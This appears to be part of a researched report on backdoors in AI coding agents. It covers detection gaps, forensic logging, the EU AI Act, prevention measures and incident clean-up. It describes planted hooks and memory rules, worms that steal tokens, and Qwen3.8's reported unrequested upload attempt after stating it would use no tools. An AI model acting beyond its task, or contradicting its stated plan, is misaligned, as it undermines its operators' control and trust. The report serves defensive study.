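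ASIS's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* reports that 66% of respondents using agents said agents make intrusion detection difficult. The accompanying explanation is about criminals who use agents to attack faster and imitate legitimate behaviour. The figure doesn't distinguish respondents who were thinking of attackers' agents from those who found their own agents' activity hard to interpret.

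### No figures on planted changes

None of the published results measures whether teams can detect planted changes to an agent's settings, instruction files or memory. Cybersecurity Insiders asked about agents' write access and policies for MCP, but not about changes to the agents themselves. Bromiley reports that 42% of respondents had observed or experienced adversarial attacks on AI models, but the figure doesn't show how many of those attacks involved hooks or stored text.

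The closest result comes from EMA's survey, in which most organisations limited agents to an approved list of MCP connections, but only 49% of those organisations had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited the list. Such an audit might find an unfamiliar server, but it would not find a hook in a settings file or a false rule in memory, and it could miss a listed server whose operator had changed its tool descriptions.

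The published percentages also can't be combined into a detection rate. To find a planted change through monitoring, a team generally has to know about the agent, have the right record, review it and recognise the problem. The same people answered EMA's questions about inventories and records, but the totals don't show how many organisations have both a reliable inventory and a complete record. If everyone who did not report a problem could do the task, 53% had the inventory and 54% had the record, so anywhere from 7% to 53% could have had both. Multiplying results from different surveys would be even less reliable, because the samples differ and a company that does one of these things well is probably better at the others too.

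A more useful survey would ask whether a team could list every hook added to its developers' machines in the past month, and whether anyone had checked who added each one. It could ask the same about instruction files and memory.

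## Advice and case work on preventing and removing backdoors

A team that can list every hook added in the past month still has to find out who added a suspicious one, what it ran and what else changed. To do this, investigators need records made before anyone suspected a problem. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to work out which records a report on a compromised agent requires.

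### The records an investigator needs

Their list has 17 entries. These are the most useful ones for tracing a runtime backdoor:

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent read and wrote, with the source of outside data | When a planted note entered memory, and where it came from |
| The tools available, with their versions | Whether a plugin or MCP server changed before the incident |
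| The tools the agent used, with arguments and responses | What the agent did, and what it knew when it did it |
| Actions on the operating system | What a script did after the agent started it |
| The identity and permissions behind each action | Which accounts and services the attacker could reach |
| The chain of delegation | Whether a user or another agent began the task |
| The autonomy allowed by design, and the autonomy exercised | Whether a person approved the harmful step |

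Some of these records can't be recovered later. A web page that misled an agent may have changed, and the harness may have dropped the page's text from the conversation. Pustozerova and colleagues think a version number is enough for fixed data, but if the agent can write to its memory, they want the full content recorded, because the entry that caused the harm may be gone by the time someone looks for it. They also point out that agents combine tools and data as they work, so the conditions behind an incident may never have occurred in testing.

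None of the 17 entries mentions hooks or settings files, although the entry for operating system actions might cover a hook's effects. Keeping dated copies of every settings file would fill this gap and take little storage. Another entry is for all the model's reasoning, which companies can't fully supply if the harness encrypts it.

The researchers call their list preliminary and did not test whether investigators who have these records solve cases faster. They leave open which entries should be required and how much time before and after an incident the records should cover.

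Detailed records also create risks. A compromised agent may alter its own logs, so the researchers want storage that resists tampering. They warn that an attacker might cause an incident to make the victim disclose trade secrets in the report, so they separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses. Their list includes the authentication tokens the agent used. A company would be wise to record an identifier for each token instead of the token itself, so that attackers can't steal credentials from the logs.

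### Six months of logs, and when the duty begins

The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that this period may run out before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker planted in small steps. If an agent saved a malicious rule in January and first leaked data because of it in August, a company that deletes its logs after six months would have a record of the leak but not of the session that caused it. The Act also doesn't specify that logs must cover tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company that keeps its logs longer may still lack the record it needs.

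As of December 2026, the six-month minimum does not yet apply. An amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and it postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

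The duty in Article 73 to report serious incidents has applied to providers of high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. It applies only when there has been harm, so a provider would not have to report a dormant backdoor that had caused none. It is also unclear how much the article can require at present, because Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter as postponed, and section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

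Most coding agents probably fall outside that category, because it depends largely on uses such as hiring or education. For an ordinary development team, six months is a reference point, not a legal duty. EU data protection law already applies, and it discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full conversations for a limited time, and to keep settings copies and the record of memory changes for much longer.

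### The Qwen upload and Check Point's replay

Even good records may not reveal whether someone planted a behaviour. In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a competing model from Alibaba that anyone can download and run. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* points out that many companies host such models themselves because they expect this to keep their data in-house.

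*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere asked the model to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. The model stated in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

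Cohere could not tell whether this was a deliberate mechanism or a leftover from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, explains that if Alibaba trained the model in simulated workspaces that regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Researchers soon favoured this explanation, and a Cohere co-founder said that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training.

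The behaviour was hard to study because it occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a correct detection rule when Cohere ran it again. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Cohere therefore gave the model the start of its own network command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Critics objected that this led the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arose. One of Cohere's results illustrates their point. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, as expected, since a download needs an address. The share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. But among continuations with any address, the watchlisted share only doubled, from about one in eight to one in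 four.

Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) reports on 64 replays of the upload. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) explains that in each run, the model received the recorded command up to the destination and completed it. The runs produced 52 different destinations, so no single one can have appeared in more than 13 runs. Some were invalid or apparently on the local network.

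In another experiment, Check Point started from an earlier step, where the model was checking which transfer programs were available. Swapping the order of two programs changed how often the model then wrote a network command with one of them. This sensitivity to order looks more like a habit than a plan, though a planted behaviour could also be sensitive to wording.

The replays are good evidence against a backdoor that always sends data to one fixed address, but they don't rule out one that varies its destination. As Check Point acknowledges, both experiments begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they can't measure how often a fresh task leads to an upload. They also don't show whether anyone at Alibaba intended the behaviour.

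Wes recommends denying the model broad authority until someone investigates further, because an unrequested upload is unsafe whatever caused it. A security team can cut off an agent's network access without first proving intent.

A team that suspects the runtime environment instead of the model can also test this by keeping the model, replacing the settings, instruction files and memory with clean copies, and repeating the task. If the behaviour stops, one of the replaced files probably contributed to it. The team would need the original context, and the behaviour would have to be fairly common. If it occurred once in 100,000 calls, it would almost certainly not appear in 64 runs in each environment.

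### Preventive measures and the step each one breaks

Most published advice on prevention comes from companies that sell security products, and only some of it is supported by test results. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) recommends seven measures but reports no tests of them. The table combines some of these measures with other advice and the experiments described earlier.

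| Measure | Step it breaks | Evidence | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review settings and instruction files as code | A planted change spreads through a shared repository | Advice only, from Tenable, Fogel, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra | Each change waits for a reviewer |
| Compare files with known-good hashes | The harness loads an altered file | Advice only, from Tenable | Each legitimate edit needs a new approved hash |
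| Approve each new or changed hook | A plugin update adds a command that the harness runs | Tested by Li and colleagues: attack success fell from 92% to zero when nobody approved the hook | More prompts, which people may accept out of habit |
| Write-protect instruction files and memory | The agent saves an attacker's text as guidance | Partly tested by Wang and colleagues: a written rule cut accepted changes from 87.0% to 5.0% | The rule also stopped at least 86.8% of harmless updates |
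| Limit which files the agent can reach | The agent reads secrets or alters other files | Tested by Zhu and colleagues: attack success fell by 48.1 percentage points | No loss of completed work in the test |
| Cut off the network | Data leaves, or malware arrives | Tested by Zhu and colleagues: attack success fell from 57.1% to 0.8%; it also stopped the Qwen upload | Task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points |
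| Limit the agent's credentials | An attacker moves on to other projects and services | Advice only, from Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra | More logins and requests for access |
| Block installation scripts | A malicious package runs as soon as someone installs it | Advice only, from Tenable | Some packages need extra setup by hand |

On these results, limiting file access looks like the best place to start, though it may not confine hooks.

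Tenable advises requiring the same approval for changes to an agent's settings as for changes to the automated build process. The code host has to enforce this rule, because the 2026 worms made their changes through stolen accounts, and an informal habit of asking a colleague for review would not have stopped them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend deciding in advance which agent files a repository may contain, so that a reviewer can reject an unexpected file without judging its contents. Fogel advises developers to check a downloaded repository's agent files before opening it in any AI tool.

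Tenable proposes that a team record hashes when it creates a repository and check them on the build server before any AI task runs. But Tenable's analysis found that the worm also added hooks to settings in the developer's home folder, which is not on the build server. A useful check would also have to run on laptops and cover the scripts that a hook starts. If the team records its hashes after the attack, the check will not detect the planted change. Agent memory changes too often for this method, so a defence that tracks where text came from, such as DASGuard, suits it better.

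The write-protection result comes from a sentence telling the agent to leave certain files alone. File permissions enforced by the operating system don't depend on the model following instructions, so they should be harder to defeat. They are of limited use if the agent runs under the developer's own account, because the agent can then usually change the permissions back.

Blocking installation scripts stops only attacks that rely on them. It would not have stopped Hades or the May attack on Microsoft's Python package, since neither used one.

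Fogel suggests requiring confirmation before an agent pushes code or writes to another repository. This guards against a misled agent, but malware that has stolen the agent's token can push code without the agent. A token that works for only one repository limits what either the agent or the malware can change.

A team can also keep an inventory of the hooks, MCP servers and skills on every machine. Fogel recommends recording who introduced each one and whether it still serves only its stated purpose, and warns that a setting isn't safe merely because it is older than a known attack. Pillar Security, which published Fogel's advice, sells a product that builds such an inventory. If an AI scanner refuses to examine a file, Fogel and Tenable advise sending it for another kind of analysis rather than treating it as clean.

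### A clean-up, step by step

Suppose a reviewer finds an unfamiliar hook in the settings on a developer's laptop. The team first disconnects the laptop from the network but leaves it switched on. Disconnecting it stops further theft and prevents the malware from receiving new instructions. If the hook came from a shared repository, the team also needs to warn colleagues not to open that project.

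Next, the team preserves evidence by copying the computer's working memory, which is lost at shutdown, and then the disk. The copy should include every layer of settings, the instruction files, the agent's memory, installed plugins, session transcripts and the harness's version number. Analysts should read these files on a separate machine in a plain text viewer, because starting the harness could run the hook again. They should be careful about giving the files to an AI agent, since a planted instruction could mislead it as it did the developer's agent. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers may exploit agents that analyse incidents.

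The team then inspects every place listed in the earlier table where a change can last, along with scheduled tasks, background services and the keys accepted for remote login. It should look early for anything that restores other changes, such as the scheduled task in Zenity's demonstration. The team often has to search beyond the laptop. Fogel reports that Hades could use the developer's remote login keys to copy itself to other machines, and could add a build workflow that collected a repository's stored credentials and then deleted the traces of its run. The team therefore needs to check every machine and repository that the developer could reach.

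This inspection should also establish when the first change was made, because only a copy from before that date is safe to restore. The team then reinstalls the operating system and the harness from a trusted source, restores the project from a reviewed version, and rebuilds the agent's memory from entries whose origin is known. Deleting only the hook would be much faster, but it works only if the inspection found everything else the attacker changed. A full rebuild may be excessive for a false note in memory if the records show that the agent never acted on it. Companies that publish packages must also replace infected copies in their internal stores, or the rebuilt machine may reinstall the worm.

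Finally, the team replaces every credential that the agent or the developer's account could use. These include remote login keys and tokens for code hosts, package registries, cloud services, model providers and MCP servers. The team should create the new credentials on a clean machine, since malware on the old machine could steal them immediately. Missing even one credential could let attackers back in, which is one possible explanation for the second attack on Microsoft's durabletask project.

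### Whether to revoke a stolen token at once

Leaving credentials until last conflicts with common advice. Tenable tells developers to replace their GitHub tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package, without waiting for proof of a compromise. The reasoning is sound because even after the laptop is isolated, an attacker who has copied the token can keep planting settings in other repositories until someone revokes it.

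However, revoking the token can set off the worm's file-deletion service on a machine that is still infected. Fogel therefore recommends isolating the machine, removing the service and its stored copy of the token, and only then revoking the token. The team should also confirm that the service is gone before revoking other stolen credentials.

The two pieces of advice are easier to reconcile if isolating the machine takes only minutes. According to Fogel, the deletion starts when GitHub returns a rejection, which a machine with no network connection can't receive. A team could therefore isolate the machine, copy the disk and revoke the token from another computer on the same day, before the full inspection and rebuild. Reconnecting the old system with the service still in place could then trigger the deletion. Fogel's account is based only on the code, and another version might react to a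 lost connection, so copying the disk first is worth the short delay in revoking the token.

The decision is harder when a token was stolen from several machines, or from one that nobody can find, because revoking it could trigger deletion on any infected machine still online. If the developers' files have recent backups that the malware can't reach, revoking the token is probably the lesser harm, because the company can restore a home folder more easily than it can trace changes across dozens of repositories. Without such backups, a short delay to find and isolate the machines may be justified, as long as someone monitors how the token is used. If the token came from a temporary build server that holds nothing of value, the team can revoke it at once.
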